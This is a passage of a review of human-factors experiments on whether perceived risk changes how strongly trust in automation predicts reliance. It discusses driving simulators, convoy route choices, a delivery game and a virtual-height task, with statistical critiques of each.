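Y is either search performance or monitoring, and T is trust. U is 1 when the warnings are unreliable and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 in fog and 0 in clear weather. The slope of trust is b1 + b4U + b5F. For search performance, b1 is positive and b4 is negative, so the slope is flatter with unreliable warnings. For monitoring, b1 is negative and b5 is positive, so the slope is closer to zero in fog. (A real analysis would also have to allow for the fact that the same person supplies four of the data points.)

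The abstract gives the directions of these effects but not their sizes, so it doesn't show whether a trust questionnaire would predict monitoring in fog almost as well as in sunshine or hardly at all.

Chance alone does not explain these results very well. With two behaviours and two kinds of risk, there are four possible moderating effects. If none existed and the tests were independent, two or more would be significant at the 5% level only about 1.4% of the time. But Petersen and colleagues also recorded how often drivers looked up, how they took over, how fast they reacted on the search task, their heart rate and their skin conductance. The 1.4% would be too low if the researchers tried several of these measures before settling on two.

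The pattern in the table is harder to reconcile with a general claim about risk. If danger made trust matter less, unreliable warnings and fog should each have weakened both relations, but each clearly weakened only one. With 37 drivers, the study may have been too small to detect the other two effects. A more specific reading is that false alarms interfere with searching a screen and fog interferes with looking at a road, neither of which requires drivers to feel in danger.

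Unreliable warnings lowered trust, while visibility had no significant effect on it. Trust also seemed to grow over time when the system was reliable. Preliminary results from 27 drivers looked similar.

Ebinger and colleagues found that trust fell when their simulated car swerved in heavy rain. The Michigan researchers varied weather and errors independently and found that only the errors lowered trust, so the swerves may have contributed more to that fall than the rain did.

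### Why reliability is a doubtful measure of risk

Chancey and colleagues varied reliability and risk separately, whereas the driving experiment treated low reliability as the risk. Depending on an unreliable aid can be risky, but reliability also changes trust, and it gives drivers a reason to behave differently regardless of how much they trust the aid. A moderating effect of reliability is therefore hard to interpret.

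The unreliable warnings may not have made a bad outcome more likely. The car never failed to warn of a vehicle in its path, so a driver who obeyed every warning would have avoided the 25-point penalty equally well with either system. With the unreliable one, she would have lost time, because each false alarm took her away from the screen unnecessarily. There was still some risk that a driver who had heard several false alarms would ignore a true one, as in the "cry wolf" effect. Drivers also didn't know that every error would be a false alarm, so they may have worried about misses that never happened. Whether they did depends on the risk they perceived, not on the reliability that the researchers set.

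The time lost to false alarms could produce the moderating effect even if risk played no part. A trusting driver might keep her eyes on the screen until a warning sounds, while a wary driver keeps looking up. The trusting driver would get much more searching done when warnings were reliable, but unreliable warnings would also interrupt her with false alarms and reduce that advantage. Her trust may have affected her willingness to leave the road to the car exactly as before, but earned her fewer points because the system was less reliable.

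A curved relation between trust and performance would have a similar effect. In an invented example, drivers whose trust is 4 or lower find 40 targets per drive, and other drivers find 10 more for each point above 4. With reliable warnings, trust runs from 5 to 7, and drivers find 50, 60 or 70 targets. With unreliable warnings, trust runs from 2 to 4, and they all find 40. A researcher who fits a straight line to each condition will get a slope of 10 in the first and 0 in the second, and will report that reliability moderates the effect of trust. But the same curve describes all the drivers, and reliability only changed where they fall on it. This objection applies less to fog, because fog left average trust about the same.

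The trust ratings in the 2018 report are another problem. After each drive, drivers answered five questions on a scale from 1 ("no trust at all") to 7 ("complete trust"), and the researchers averaged the answers. Most of the questions concern how well and how consistently the automation performed, so drivers of an unreliable car should give lower ratings almost by definition. Two of them also ask whether the automation enabled "safe multi-tasking", and a driver who has just found many Qs has good reason to answer that it did. If the final analysis used the same ratings, trust and search performance may be related partly because better performance raised the trust ratings.

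The choice of false alarms matters too. *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust* (Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2019) proposed combining two levels of risk with four alarm conditions to separate the effects of false alarms from those of misses. *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust* (Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2020) then reported that misses harmed trust more than false alarms did, and that risky roads strengthened these effects. Although this finding concerns how errors affect trust rather than how trust affects behaviour, it suggests that an aid's errors and the danger of the road are worth varying independently, and that an experiment with only false alarms uses the milder kind of error.

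### What the fog changed

Fog seems to be a better measure of situational risk because it does not affect the quality of the warnings, but it does change how much a driver can gain by looking.

In clear weather, a stopped vehicle came into view 14 seconds away, about six seconds before the warning. A driver who looked up during those six seconds could see which lane the vehicle was in and prepare to take over. In fog, the warning played just before the vehicle appeared. Drivers who looked up any earlier saw only fog, so even very anxious drivers had less reason to look.

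The relation between trust and monitoring could therefore have weakened in two ways. Trusting drivers may have found the fog frightening and looked up more, as wary drivers already did. Or wary drivers may have noticed there was little to see and looked up less. The invented figures below show the share of a drive that each driver spends watching the road.

| | Wary driver (trust 3) | Trusting driver (trust 6) | Change per point of trust |
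|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 60% | 30% | −10 points |
| Fog, if trusting drivers look up more | 60% | 48% | −4 points |
| Fog, if wary drivers look up less | 42% | 30% | −4 points |

The slopes in fog are identical, but the consequences for reliance are opposite. Risk makes people check the car more in the first case and less in the second, where the drop in checking is not because they have come to trust the car. The moderating effect alone does not distinguish the two cases, but average monitoring would, since it rises from 45% to 54% in the first and falls to 36% in the second.

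It is also unclear whether drivers found the fog risky. Petersen and colleagues asked about perceived risk after every drive but reported results only for trust. The fog may not have been very alarming, since the car still warned drivers in time, drivers still lost 25 points for a collision, and seven seconds is not especially short for pressing a brake pedal. But people bring their experience of real fog to a simulator and may feel uneasy even when the task is no harder.

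Drivers' behaviour is a poor substitute for asking them how much risk they perceive and how much they trust the car. *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (2022) had automated cars react to merging and braking vehicles, and found that drivers' use of the brakes indicated both high perceived risk and low trust. A driver who brakes may be worried about the road, the car, or both.

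A better test would keep the view of the road and the reliability of the warnings the same, but deduct 100 points for a collision on some drives and 5 on others. A weaker relation between trust and monitoring on the 100-point drives would be much better evidence that risk was responsible, particularly if drivers also rated those drives as riskier.

The fog result shows a change in how well trust predicts monitoring, and lower trust does not explain it. It is less certain that perceived risk caused this change.

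### Other drivers, on simulated and real roads

Two other studies measured perceived risk and trust separately. *No Risk No Trust* (2019), by Li and colleagues, first examined what made people see nine driving scenarios as risky. Participants judged risk by the type of traffic and by whether other vehicles behaved abnormally. The researchers then gave people introductory information about the automation's reliability and varied the riskiness of the situation. Trust was highest, and perceived relational risk lowest, when people had read that the system was highly reliable and drove in a low-risk situation.

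Trust seems to have been lower in the riskier situation, which appears to conflict with the fog result, but the two situations differed. The automation has to deal with a vehicle that behaves abnormally, and people may reasonably doubt that it can. The fog in the Michigan simulator mainly limited what the driver could see and did not make the warnings worse. Both findings are also about what people thought of the automation, so they do not show whether risk changes the effect of trust on reliance.

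Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, studied drivers on public roads rather than in a simulator. Thirty people drove a Toyota Corolla around Delft and Rotterdam, partly by hand and partly with Level 2 automation, which controlled the speed and helped with the steering but required the driver to supervise all the time. The route had a quiet stretch of highway, a busy stretch with several interchanges, and a narrow, winding road with roundabouts. On average, trust in the automation was 65.4% of the scale and perceived risk was 36.0%.

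Every 40 seconds, an experimenter in the back seat asked drivers to rate their trust in the automation and their trust in the situation. Trust in the situation was slightly lower on the busy highway (82.1%) than on the quiet one (84.9%), but trust in the automation did not differ reliably between the roads. This agrees with the fog result and suggests that drivers can worry more about a road without trusting the automation less.

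Perceived risk did not differ reliably between the roads either, although about 13 more vehicles per hour merged in front of the car on the busy highway. Labelling the two highways "low risk" and "high risk" would have been wrong about how they felt to these drivers, and the same could be true of clear weather and fog. However, the measure was not very good. Drivers had to squeeze a sensor with their thumb whenever they perceived risk. Half of them admitted that they sometimes forgot, and only eight had no difficulty with the task.

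Stapel and colleagues also checked whether changes in each driver's trust were related to changes in how long that driver kept their right foot away from the pedals, which they treated as a sign of reliance. The correlation was −0.02. With so few data points, the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.30 and 0.26, so a modest relation in either direction remains possible.

Foot position may also be a poor measure of trust. Drivers kept their feet closer to the pedals on the quiet highway than on the busy one, the opposite of what one would expect if risk made them careful. All but one drove the quiet stretch first, and Stapel and colleagues suggest that drivers may have come to rely on the car more as the trip went on, or may just have wanted to stretch their legs.

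## Choosing a route when the stakes are described as high

The drivers in the Michigan simulator could lose points. In some other experiments, participants lose nothing by choosing badly, because the danger exists only in a cover story, an imaginary situation in which the researchers ask them to act. Unlike the threat of a longer session, a cover story can involve harm to other people, for example by putting a convoy on a street where bombs have exploded or a nurse in the path of a delivery robot.

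Two of these experiments seem to contradict each other. Perkins and colleagues (2010), in *Designing for Human-Centered Systems*, found that people relied less on an automated route planner when the story they were given described greater driving hazards. Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, found that people followed a human adviser less when an attack was more likely, and took this to suggest that people relied more on an automated tool.

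The planner result fits the theory of Mayer and colleagues, in which people rely only if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. A simpler explanation is that drivers who heard about a flooded road may have doubted that the planner had any data on the flood. The hazards would then have raised relational risk as well as situational risk, and given drivers a new reason to think poorly of the planner. Perkins and colleagues studied what people did but not how much they trusted the planner, so their result fits both explanations.

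### A convoy, an adviser and a map

In the experiment by Lyons and Stokes, 40 people each chose convoy routes in three scenarios, where the potential for attack was low, moderate or high. A human adviser told them which route to take, and an automated map gave them information about the routes. They followed the adviser less in the riskier decisions. However, they reported no difference between their intention to rely on the adviser and on the map.

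Hoff and Bashir suggested that this result might reflect a general inclination towards automation when risk is high. But the adviser gave no reasons for his recommendation, and in the high-risk scenario it always contradicted the record of past attacks. Participants who rejected it may have been following the only evidence they had.

Suppose, for example, that a participant thinks an adviser's unexplained recommendation has a 70% chance of naming the safer of two routes. In a quiet district, the map shows a few attacks on the route he recommends, a pattern that is 1.5 times as likely if the other route is safer. The odds that he is right fall from 70:30 to 70:45, or 61%, so she still follows him. In a dangerous district, the map shows many attacks on his route, a pattern that is 4 times as likely if the other route is safer. The odds fall to 70:120, or 37%, and she takes the other route.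 Her opinions of the adviser and of maps are the same in both districts, but an experimenter who recorded only her choices would see her turn to automation as the danger grew.

*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) also raises doubts about whether the adviser's recommendations were consistent across scenarios. If they were not, participants may have responded to changes in the advice rather than to the danger. The small sample makes the size of any change in participants' choices uncertain. If each of 40 people makes one choice in a scenario, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Comparing the same people across scenarios helps reduce this uncertainty, but it doesn't resolve the possible inconsistency in the advice.

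Lyons and Stokes did not measure trust, but the answers about intentions weakly suggest that danger did not change trust in either the adviser or the map. In the framework that Lee and See use, trust affects behaviour through intentions, so a large change in trust should have changed those answers too. With 40 people, though, the study could easily have missed a modest change.

### The same convoy with 126 students

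People do not always follow automation when lives are at stake. Pearson and colleagues begin with a 2002 collision between a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. Automated systems told one pilot to climb and the other to descend. The second pilot descended as directed, but the first ignored the system and obeyed an air traffic controller who had told him to descend too. A single crash can't establish what people generally prefer, but it is a real case of the conflict that the convoy task imitates.

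For their own experiment, Pearson and colleagues recruited 126 students, with an average age of 19, who took part online for course credit. Each student decided once which of three routes a convoy should take across a hostile city. A map showed where bombs had exploded and where insurgents were active, and one route had the fewest bomb sites and the least enemy territory beside it. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended another route, based on information he had obtained separately. Neither the map nor the officer supported the third route. Students saw the map first, the video first, or both together.

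After choosing, the students rated their trust in the officer and in the map, their workload and, with a single question, the risk they perceived. They had already answered questions about their general tendency to trust. Perceived risk varied only because students judged the situation differently. Pearson and colleagues did not assign anyone to a safer or more dangerous city.

Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more. With workload and general trust held constant, students one standard deviation higher in perceived risk were 0.23 standard deviations higher in trust. The corresponding standardised coefficient for general trust was 0.50. Perceived risk also predicted higher ratings of the officer's ability, benevolence and integrity, the three qualities on which trust depends in Mayer and colleagues' theory. It did not predict trust in the map, which was lower among students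 who reported a higher workload (−0.25).

The workload result rests on a poor measure. Answers to its questions agreed so little that its internal consistency was only 0.49, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. Pearson and colleagues point out that one question asks about physical effort, which makes little sense for a task done with a mouse. They suggest that busy people may have had less capacity left to judge whether the map deserved trust. It is equally possible that not understanding the map made some students find the task harder and trust the map less.

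The direction of cause is also unclear for risk. Students may have turned to the officer because they felt the convoy was in danger, or taking him seriously may have strengthened their sense of danger. A tendency to rate everything highly would also produce a positive correlation, but then perceived risk should probably have predicted trust in the map too. Evidence that risk changes trust in automation is mixed even in studies that compared low-risk and high-risk situations. In two experiments for the dissertation *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, Satterfield found that trust fell after people had experienced failures in training, but did not consistently find that it fell when risk was higher.

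Pearson and colleagues' results may be compatible with those of Lyons and Stokes, although Pearson and colleagues present them as contradictory. Lyons and Stokes compared the same people's choices across scenarios, whereas Pearson and colleagues compared different people's trust in one scenario. More attacks on the map could make everyone less likely to choose the adviser's route, even if more worried people trusted him more than less worried people did at any given number of attacks.

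### Whether trust predicted the route

The students' choice of route measures reliance, so this experiment recorded trust, reliance and perceived risk in the same people. *In Automation We Trust?* covers only the analyses of trust. *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (Pearson, Welk and colleagues, 2016), a second paper on the experiment, reports that slightly more students followed the officer than the map, but the difference was not significant. Reliance also did not differ significantly with perceived risk or workload. The second paper does not report whether students who trusted the officer more were more likely to take his route, or whether perceived risk changed that relation.

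The data could have addressed moderation with an equation for the students who followed either the officer or the map:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1D + b2K + b3DK

Here p is the probability of following the officer, D is how much more a student trusts the officer than the map (with both ratings on a common scale), and K is perceived risk. Modeling the logarithm of the odds keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1, and b3 again measures moderation.

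Even then, the timing of the questionnaire would be a problem, because students rated their trust after choosing a route. Someone who has just sent a convoy down the officer's route has a motive to rate him well, so a link between trust and choice could arise because reliance influenced the trust ratings. Wiczorek and Manzey avoided this problem in their chemical plant by collecting the ratings before the behaviour they analysed.

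An experiment on X-ray screening gives some reason to expect a weak link between trust and reliance when two advisers disagree. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many participants made little use of either. Among those who did use advice, people who liked the automation better than the person came to rely on it relatively more during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly related to reliance. The summary describes no manipulation of risk, so the experiment doesn't show whether higher stakes would have restored the link, but it suggests that the students' trust ratings are a poor guide to which route they took.

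Pearson and colleagues offer another reason for the lack of clear results on reliance. They concede that the map was "not true automation", because it made the answer obvious but did not take over any part of the task. The same doubt applies to Lyons and Stokes's experiment, whose task they adapted. People can follow a map of past attacks because they fear an attack, without having any opinion about automated tools.

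With three routes to choose from, people who reject the officer's advice do not have to follow the map. *Leading the Convoy* compares the choices of 126 students with those of 29 members of US special operations forces, whose average age was 38. A larger share of the soldiers took the route that neither the officer nor the map favoured (p = 0.011, just below the threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set to allow for several tests). These soldiers apparently trusted their own judgement over both. The shares who followed the map or the officer did not differ reliably between the groups.

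The soldiers also perceived less risk than the students given the same story, by about three quarters of a standard deviation, and reported a lower workload. But they differed from the students in age, training and experience of convoys, so we cannot conclude that low perceived risk made them independent. If experience both lowered their perceived risk and gave them confidence in their own judgement, perceived risk and reliance would be related even if neither affected the other.

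### Handing a delivery to a machine

*Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents* (Liehner, Brauner and colleagues, 2021) describes a delivery game from RWTH Aachen University that used a cover story to separate several kinds of danger. In the game, 43 people decided 108 times whether an automated vehicle or a human worker should transport a package. The human worker always succeeded. The vehicle's displayed reliability was 60%, 80% or 100%, and its failures could damage things or injure people. After each decision, participants saw the profit or loss and whether anyone had been hurt, and the screen showed a running count of injuries.

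The researchers varied what was in the vehicle's way: nothing, valuable property, people, or both. Even with nothing in the way, the vehicle could damage itself. They also set the game in a warehouse, a city or a hospital, where a robot had to carry a liver to an operating room. Every participant experienced every combination.

| What the vehicle could harm | Share of deliveries given to the vehicle |
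|---|---|
| Only itself | 64% |
| Property | 73% |
| People | 36% |
| People and property | 42% |

The possibility of injury roughly halved delegation compared with the possibility of property damage. Liehner and colleagues report an effect size of 0.88 for the type of risk, on a scale (generalised eta squared) that runs from 0 to 1. This must be a mistake. The test statistic they give, F = 51.20 with 1.93 and 81.13 degrees of freedom, implies a partial eta squared of

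(51.20 × 1.93) / (51.20 × 1.93 + 81.13) = 0.55

and the generalised version cannot be larger than the partial one. An effect of this size would still be large.

In the table, reliance does not consistently fall as risk rises. A planned comparison found that participants delegated less, on average, in the three rows with something to harm than in the first row, but they delegated more when only property was in the way. In interviews, they said they considered property damage negligible, which explains why it didn't deter them from delegating but not why they delegated more. They also said that no sum of money could justify an injury. Who or what might be harmed mattered most, and the researchers' ranking from "no risk" to "property and personal risk" does not capture that well.

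Reliability had an even larger effect. Participants delegated 27% of deliveries to the vehicle when it was 60% reliable, 45% at 80%, and 89% at 100%. Risk and reliability also interacted, as the definition of risk implies. If a collision with a person has severity s, the expected harm is 0.4s at 60% reliability, 0.2s at 80%, and zero at 100%. Danger to bystanders should therefore reduce delegation less as reliability improves, and the results fit this prediction. When only people were at risk, participants delegated 83% of deliveries to the 100% reliable vehicle. Since the average for that kind of risk was 36%, they must have delegated only about 13% to the less reliable vehicles.

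This interaction involves the vehicle's actual record rather than participants' trust in it, so it does not show that risk moderates the link between trust and reliance. A participant could distrust the vehicle and still delegate because the screen showed no errors. Liehner and colleagues asked about trust in autonomous systems in general before the game began, but they do not report testing whether that attitude predicted delegation more strongly when people were in the way. With only 43 participants, such a test would have been unlikely to detect a moderate difference.

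The setting made a small difference. Participants delegated 56% of deliveries in the warehouse, 54% in the city and 52% in the hospital, although the rules, stated probabilities and profits were the same in all three. They described the hospital as a fragile place where small mistakes could have dramatic consequences, so the pictures had apparently made the stakes seem higher.

### What a described danger can stand in for

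None of these experiments tests whether risk moderates the link between trust and reliance.

| Experiment | Source of differences in risk | What the researchers measured | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins and colleagues | Described driving hazards | Reliance | Risk lowered reliance |
| Lyons and Stokes | Described potential for attack | Reliance and intentions | Risk, or the contradicted advice, lowered reliance on the human |
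| Pearson and colleagues | Students' own ratings | Trust and reliance | Perceived risk went with trust in the human |
| *Leading the Convoy* | Ratings by students and soldiers | Reliance | Two groups differed in perceived risk and in reliance |
| Liehner and colleagues | Depicted people and property | Reliance, and trust in automation in general | Danger to people lowered reliance |

The convoy experiment with 126 students and the delivery game come closest to testing whether perceived risk changes the link between trust and reliance, since both measured reliance and some form of trust. Reanalyzing either might give a first indication, but the students rated their trust too late, and the players rated automation in general rather than the vehicle in the game.

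Even with the right analysis, a null result would be hard to interpret in a study that creates risk only through a cover story, because an imaginary ambush doesn't make anyone in the laboratory vulnerable. Participants who distrust an aid may follow it anyway to finish quickly. If they do so whether the story is mild or frightening, trust will not predict reliance at either level. Researchers would learn that the story didn't change behavior, but little about what participants would do if they had something to lose.

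Positive results have a different weakness, which is that participants can work out how a responsible convoy leader ought to behave and act accordingly. In the delivery game, everyone saw scenes with and without bystanders dozens of times, so they could easily guess that the researchers were interested in the bystanders. Their median decision time averaged about four seconds, which is long enough to notice a picture of a person and follow a rule such as "never risk an injury", but doesn't suggest that they deliberated much.

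People may not give each consequence in a story the weight they would give it in reality, as the game's imaginary money shows. The profit from manual delivery was alternately 10% above and 10% below the vehicle's expected profit. Someone who went by expected profit alone would have used the vehicle about half the time, whatever its reliability, but participants used the perfectly reliable vehicle on 89% of deliveries. They received no payment for taking part, and they seem to have focused more on the vehicle's record and the people in its way than on the imaginary profits.

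Describing a danger to participants simulates the real danger better for some jobs than for others. A convoy planner at headquarters or a hospital dispatcher also learns of danger through maps, figures and reports, and someone else gets hurt if the decision is wrong. An experiment can reproduce most of what they see, but not their responsibility for the outcome. Pilots and drivers also face physical danger themselves, and a paragraph of text can't make participants afraid of falling, as researchers have since tried to do with virtual reality.

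How well a story works depends partly on the participants. A convoy that soldiers find routine may excite or confuse students. Cafarelli and Hansman (2010), in *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, dealt with this by having military pilots fly simulated combat and non-combat missions, which their work had prepared them for.

Researchers could also write stories that change the stakes without changing the advice. In the convoy task, the map, the officer and the chance of attack could stay the same while the trucks carry either empty crates or 50 evacuated families. Participants would rate their trust in the map and the officer before choosing a route, and afterwards rate how much they felt was at stake. Extra bomb sites on the map could then not explain any change in how well trust predicted the route.

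## Working at a virtual height, and growing used to risk

Psychologists at Humboldt University in Berlin built a virtual-reality task in which participants wear a headset and walk along a ramp from which they can fall. The ramp appears to be either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research* reports medium to large effects in a first check of whether the height worked as intended. In an experiment published in 2023, the researchers then gave participants an automated aid and found that they checked it more when they were high up, although they trusted it no less.

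The aid and the information people could check it against were the same regardless of height, so the result is easier to interpret than those of the foggy drives, where drivers could see less, or the convoy task, where the map contradicted the adviser. Participants were also on the ramp themselves, so they did not have to imagine a mistake hurting somebody else.

### The ramp and the two aids

Participants played an operator on another planet who travels in a capsule to restart "information clouds" that have frozen inside tall masts. To reach a cloud, they extended a ramp from the capsule and crossed it by walking on the laboratory floor. The planet has seven atmospheric conditions, and six of them destroy the ramp unless the operator first coats it with the matching alloy. A wrong diagnosis of the atmosphere could make the ramp crack, with visible and audible warnings, and anyone who did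 not get back to the capsule in time fell for 1.5 seconds before the scene faded to white.

Four readings (electricity, temperature, cosmic radiation and pH) identified the condition. One or two abnormal readings meant a harmful atmosphere, and the combination showed which kind it was. If all four were normal, the ramp needed no coating.

The researchers compared two kinds of aid. Information automation gathers and analyses data but leaves the conclusion to the user, like the map in the convoy task. Decision automation also recommends an action or carries it out. Here, the information automation showed whether something was wrong and whether the cause was "chemical" or "energetic", which narrowed six possible faults to three. The user then had to check two readings to identify the fault. The decision automation named the exact fault and the liquids to mix for the alloy. Its users could act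 without checking any readings, though they needed the same two to confirm the diagnosis.

In earlier experiments, people generally checked an aid less when it did more of the job for them. The Berlin researchers suspected this was partly because nothing bad happened to participants who missed an error. They predicted that near the ground, people with decision automation would check less than the others, but that at 70 metres they would check just as much.

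Both aids were always right, but the researchers told participants only that the aid was very reliable and that they should always verify its diagnosis for their own safety. Thirty-one people used the information automation and 34 used the decision automation. Each completed eight blocks of four trials, alternating between the two heights, and half started high up. They practised beforehand in a white space with few cues to height, so the drop would still be new to them.

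The main measure of verification was the share of the necessary readings that a participant opened. Two readings were necessary when there was a fault, and all four when there was none. The researchers also timed participants' decisions. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after their first block at each height, and rated their trust from 0 to 100% after the first and last blocks.

### More checking without less trust

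The table gives the average effect of height across both groups. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation an effect accounts for, after excluding variation due to the other effects.

| Measure | At 70 metres, compared with half a metre | F(1, 63) | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk, single question | Higher | 64.62 | 0.51 |
| Perceived risk, questionnaire | Higher | 24.61 | 0.28 |
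| Trust | No reliable difference | Below 1 | Not given |
| Necessary readings opened | More | 7.32 | 0.10 |
| Time to decide | Longer | 4.24 | 0.06 |

An F below 1 means that trust ratings at the two heights differed by no more than random variation would usually produce. With 65 people each rating their trust at both heights, the data are hard to reconcile with an average change of more than about 0.37 standard deviations of the individual changes. A small drop in trust remains possible.

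The extra checking came almost entirely from people with decision automation (interaction between height and type of aid, F(1, 63) = 4.17, partial eta squared = 0.06). This pattern follows partly from how the aids worked. People with information automation had to open two readings to find the fault, so danger could hardly make them open more, except when the aid reported no fault and a careful user would open all four. Their results are better read as a measure of how much checking the task needs than as evidence that the height did not affect them.

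They also help to rule out the explanation that participants were afraid to step out onto the ramp and put off the walk by lingering at the control panel and opening readings. Such fear should have made both groups take longer to decide at 70 metres, but the delay occurred mainly in the group with decision automation. The evidence for this difference is borderline, however (p = 0.051).

The interaction for readings is not much stronger, with a p-value of about 0.045. The 95% interval for the extra effect of height in the decision group runs from almost zero to about twice the estimate. The experiment therefore gives fair evidence that danger makes people check a full diagnosis more, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

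People with decision automation checked less than the others even at 70 metres, where the researchers had predicted no difference. The gap was 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 near the ground. The researchers conclude that laboratory experiments without risk may exaggerate how much people neglect to check highly automated aids, but that the problem is real.

After the first block at each height, people with decision automation reported less trust in their aid than people with information automation, yet they checked less. Decision automation allowed them to skip the checking, and many did. A trust questionnaire might therefore mislead anyone who uses it to predict behaviour. The researchers suggest that trust differed because someone who receives a finished diagnosis feels like a supervisor whose job is to question it, whereas someone who receives a hint sees it as help. By the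 end, both groups trusted their aids about equally.

### Three people who never checked

The researchers excluded 17 of the 82 people who came to the laboratory. Seven could not do the task, five had headsets that failed, one met the criterion for a fear of heights, and one stopped after first seeing the drop. The other three completed the experiment, but the researchers removed them as outliers because they never verified the aid's diagnosis on any trial at either height. The average participant opened 68% of the necessary readings.

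Removing these three participants makes the group with decision automation look more careful than it was. The experiment was about people who act on an aid's output without checking it, and these three did so more than anyone else. There is still a case for removing them, because the instructions said to verify every diagnosis, and a person who never does may have misunderstood the task or wanted to finish quickly.

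Excluding the three participants may also have made the effect of danger look more certain. They almost certainly had decision automation, because the information automation did not supply a diagnosis they could follow. They checked nothing near the ground or at 70 metres, so height had no effect on their verification. If all three were returned to the decision-automation group, and height made no difference to the average in the information-automation group, F would fall from 4.17 to roughly 3.8 and the p-value would rise to about 0.06. The evidence would barely change, but the p-value would cross the conventional 0.05 threshold. The interaction is best treated as suggestive with or without these participants.

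A further complication is that some of the checking was probably obedience. People who opened the readings because the instructions told them to would have done so whatever they thought of the aid, and a high ramp may have reminded them of the instruction. (The same is true of many real systems, whose manuals tell the user to supervise at all times.)

### What happened to the link between trust and reliance

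People relied on the decision automation less at 70 metres, but their average trust stayed about the same, so a fall in average trust can't explain the fall in reliance. In this experiment, danger changed behaviour in some other way, perhaps by making people less willing to take a risk on an aid they trusted just as much.

The Berlin researchers take the result as further support for Chancey's view that trust affects behaviour in the laboratory only when something is at stake. But a comparison of averages can't show how strongly trust was related to behaviour at either height.

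The published averages are consistent with an unchanged, stronger or weaker link between trust and checking at height. As a hypothetical example, suppose that near the ground, half the people with decision automation trust it at 60% and open 60% of the readings, while the other half trust it at 90% and open 40%, for an average of 50%. Suppose also that at 70 metres the average rises to 60% and nobody's trust changes. If both halves open 10 percentage points more, the link is unchanged. If only the less trusting half open more, they open 80%, and the gap between the halves doubles from 20 to 40 points. If only the more trusting half open more, everyone opens 60% and trust no longer predicts checking.

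The experiment collected most of the data a test would need, since every participant rated their trust and had their readings counted at both heights. A researcher could measure how well trust ratings from after the first block predict checking in the later blocks at each height, then test whether that relationship differs between heights. But only the 34 people with decision automation had much choice about checking. In a group that size, a single correlation of 0.3 has a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.58, so the difference between two such correlations would be very uncertain.

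The test is also harder because the aids never made a mistake, so nobody had the chance to catch one. Trust rose towards the end in both groups, and when nearly everyone trusts an aid, trust varies too little to predict much. People who opened more readings would presumably have been more likely to notice a mistake, but they could have looked at a reading without seeing that it contradicted the diagnosis, and the experiment can't show how often they would have noticed. Anyone who simply followed the decision automation was always right, so checking could only slow them down.

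A later study with the same virtual height did vary how reliable the aid was. Hösterey, whose dissertation includes the development of the task, used mediation models to test whether trust explained the effect of reliability on behaviour, with and without risk. Trust explained the effect only under risk, and only when he measured trust with a single question. He concludes that trust measures predict behaviour only when the situation involves risk, and that even then they are a limited substitute for observing behaviour.

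This study is the closest to a replication of the alarm experiment by Chancey and colleagues, with the risk of a fall in place of the risk of a longer session. It makes their claim more plausible, because a different kind of risk and a different task produced a similar pattern. As in the alarm experiment, though, the effects with and without risk may not differ reliably. The effects also appeared in a different measure, since the alarm experiment had found them in questionnaire scores and not in a single question. If risk makes trust matter in general, it is unclear why the result should depend so much on how researchers ask about trust.

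### Getting used to the drop

Participants' ratings of how risky it felt to walk over the ramp fell between the first and last blocks, and fell further at 70 metres than near the ground (F(1, 63) = 9.45, partial eta squared = 0.13). Psychologists call this weakening of a response with repeated exposure habituation. Part of the difference between heights may be a floor effect, because ratings for the low ramp were low from the start and had little room to fall. After the last block, participants still rated the high ramp as clearly riskier than the low one.

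Participants got used to the risk quickly. A trial lasted about 41 seconds on average for people with decision automation and 55 seconds for the others, so all 32 trials took 20 to 30 minutes of work. Pilots and surgeons, by comparison, face the dangers of their jobs for years.

Verification also declined over the session, but only among people with decision automation. It dropped sharply in the later blocks near the ground and much less at 70 metres. The interaction between height, type of aid and block was significant (F(3, 189) = 5.35, partial eta squared = 0.08).

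Something other than habituation must have caused most of the decline in checking. The results do not fit well with people checking less because they had become less afraid. Fear fell most at 70 metres, where checking fell least, and checking also dropped near the ground, where fear could barely fall.

The aid's record is the most likely explanation. Every time the ramp held, people gained a little evidence that the diagnosis had been right, even if they had not checked it. For someone who starts with no idea of an aid's error rate and has seen only successes, a standard rule in probability puts the chance of an error next time at 1/(successes + 2). That is 1 in 10 after eight successes and 1 in 33 after 31. Trust rose over the session, as one would expect, and people with better grounds for trusting an aid have less reason to check it.

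Because the blocks alternated, people had seen almost the same record of the automation's performance at both heights. If only that record had mattered, checking should have declined equally at both. It did not, which suggests that people gave the same chance of error more weight when an error meant a long fall, and so still found checking worth the trouble at 70 metres when they no longer did near the ground.

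The Berlin researchers expect the protective effect of danger to fade as operators get used to it. That seems reasonable over months or years, but it did not happen within their session. Participants grew less afraid, and the gap in perceived risk between the two heights narrowed, but the gap in checking widened. Experiments that bring the same people back for several sessions could show whether the gap in checking narrows later.

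The way the researchers asked about risk may explain some of the mismatch. Participants rated how risky the walk over the ramp felt, and they had already chosen a coating by the time they walked. Someone who had just confirmed the diagnosis had good reason to feel safe. Careful checking may therefore have lowered the ratings at 70 metres, which would make them weak evidence of how dangerous people thought it would be to skip the check. Asking participants about risk before they opened any readings would help to separate their initial sense of danger from the effect of checking.

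### Money at stake and a teammate that fails

Satterfield's dissertation examined both risk and experience, using money instead of height to create the risk. Satterfield first tested whether people trust an autonomous teammate differently under high risk. Shaw (2022), who was Satterfield's adviser, describes what appears to be the same experiment in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a report to the US Air Force.

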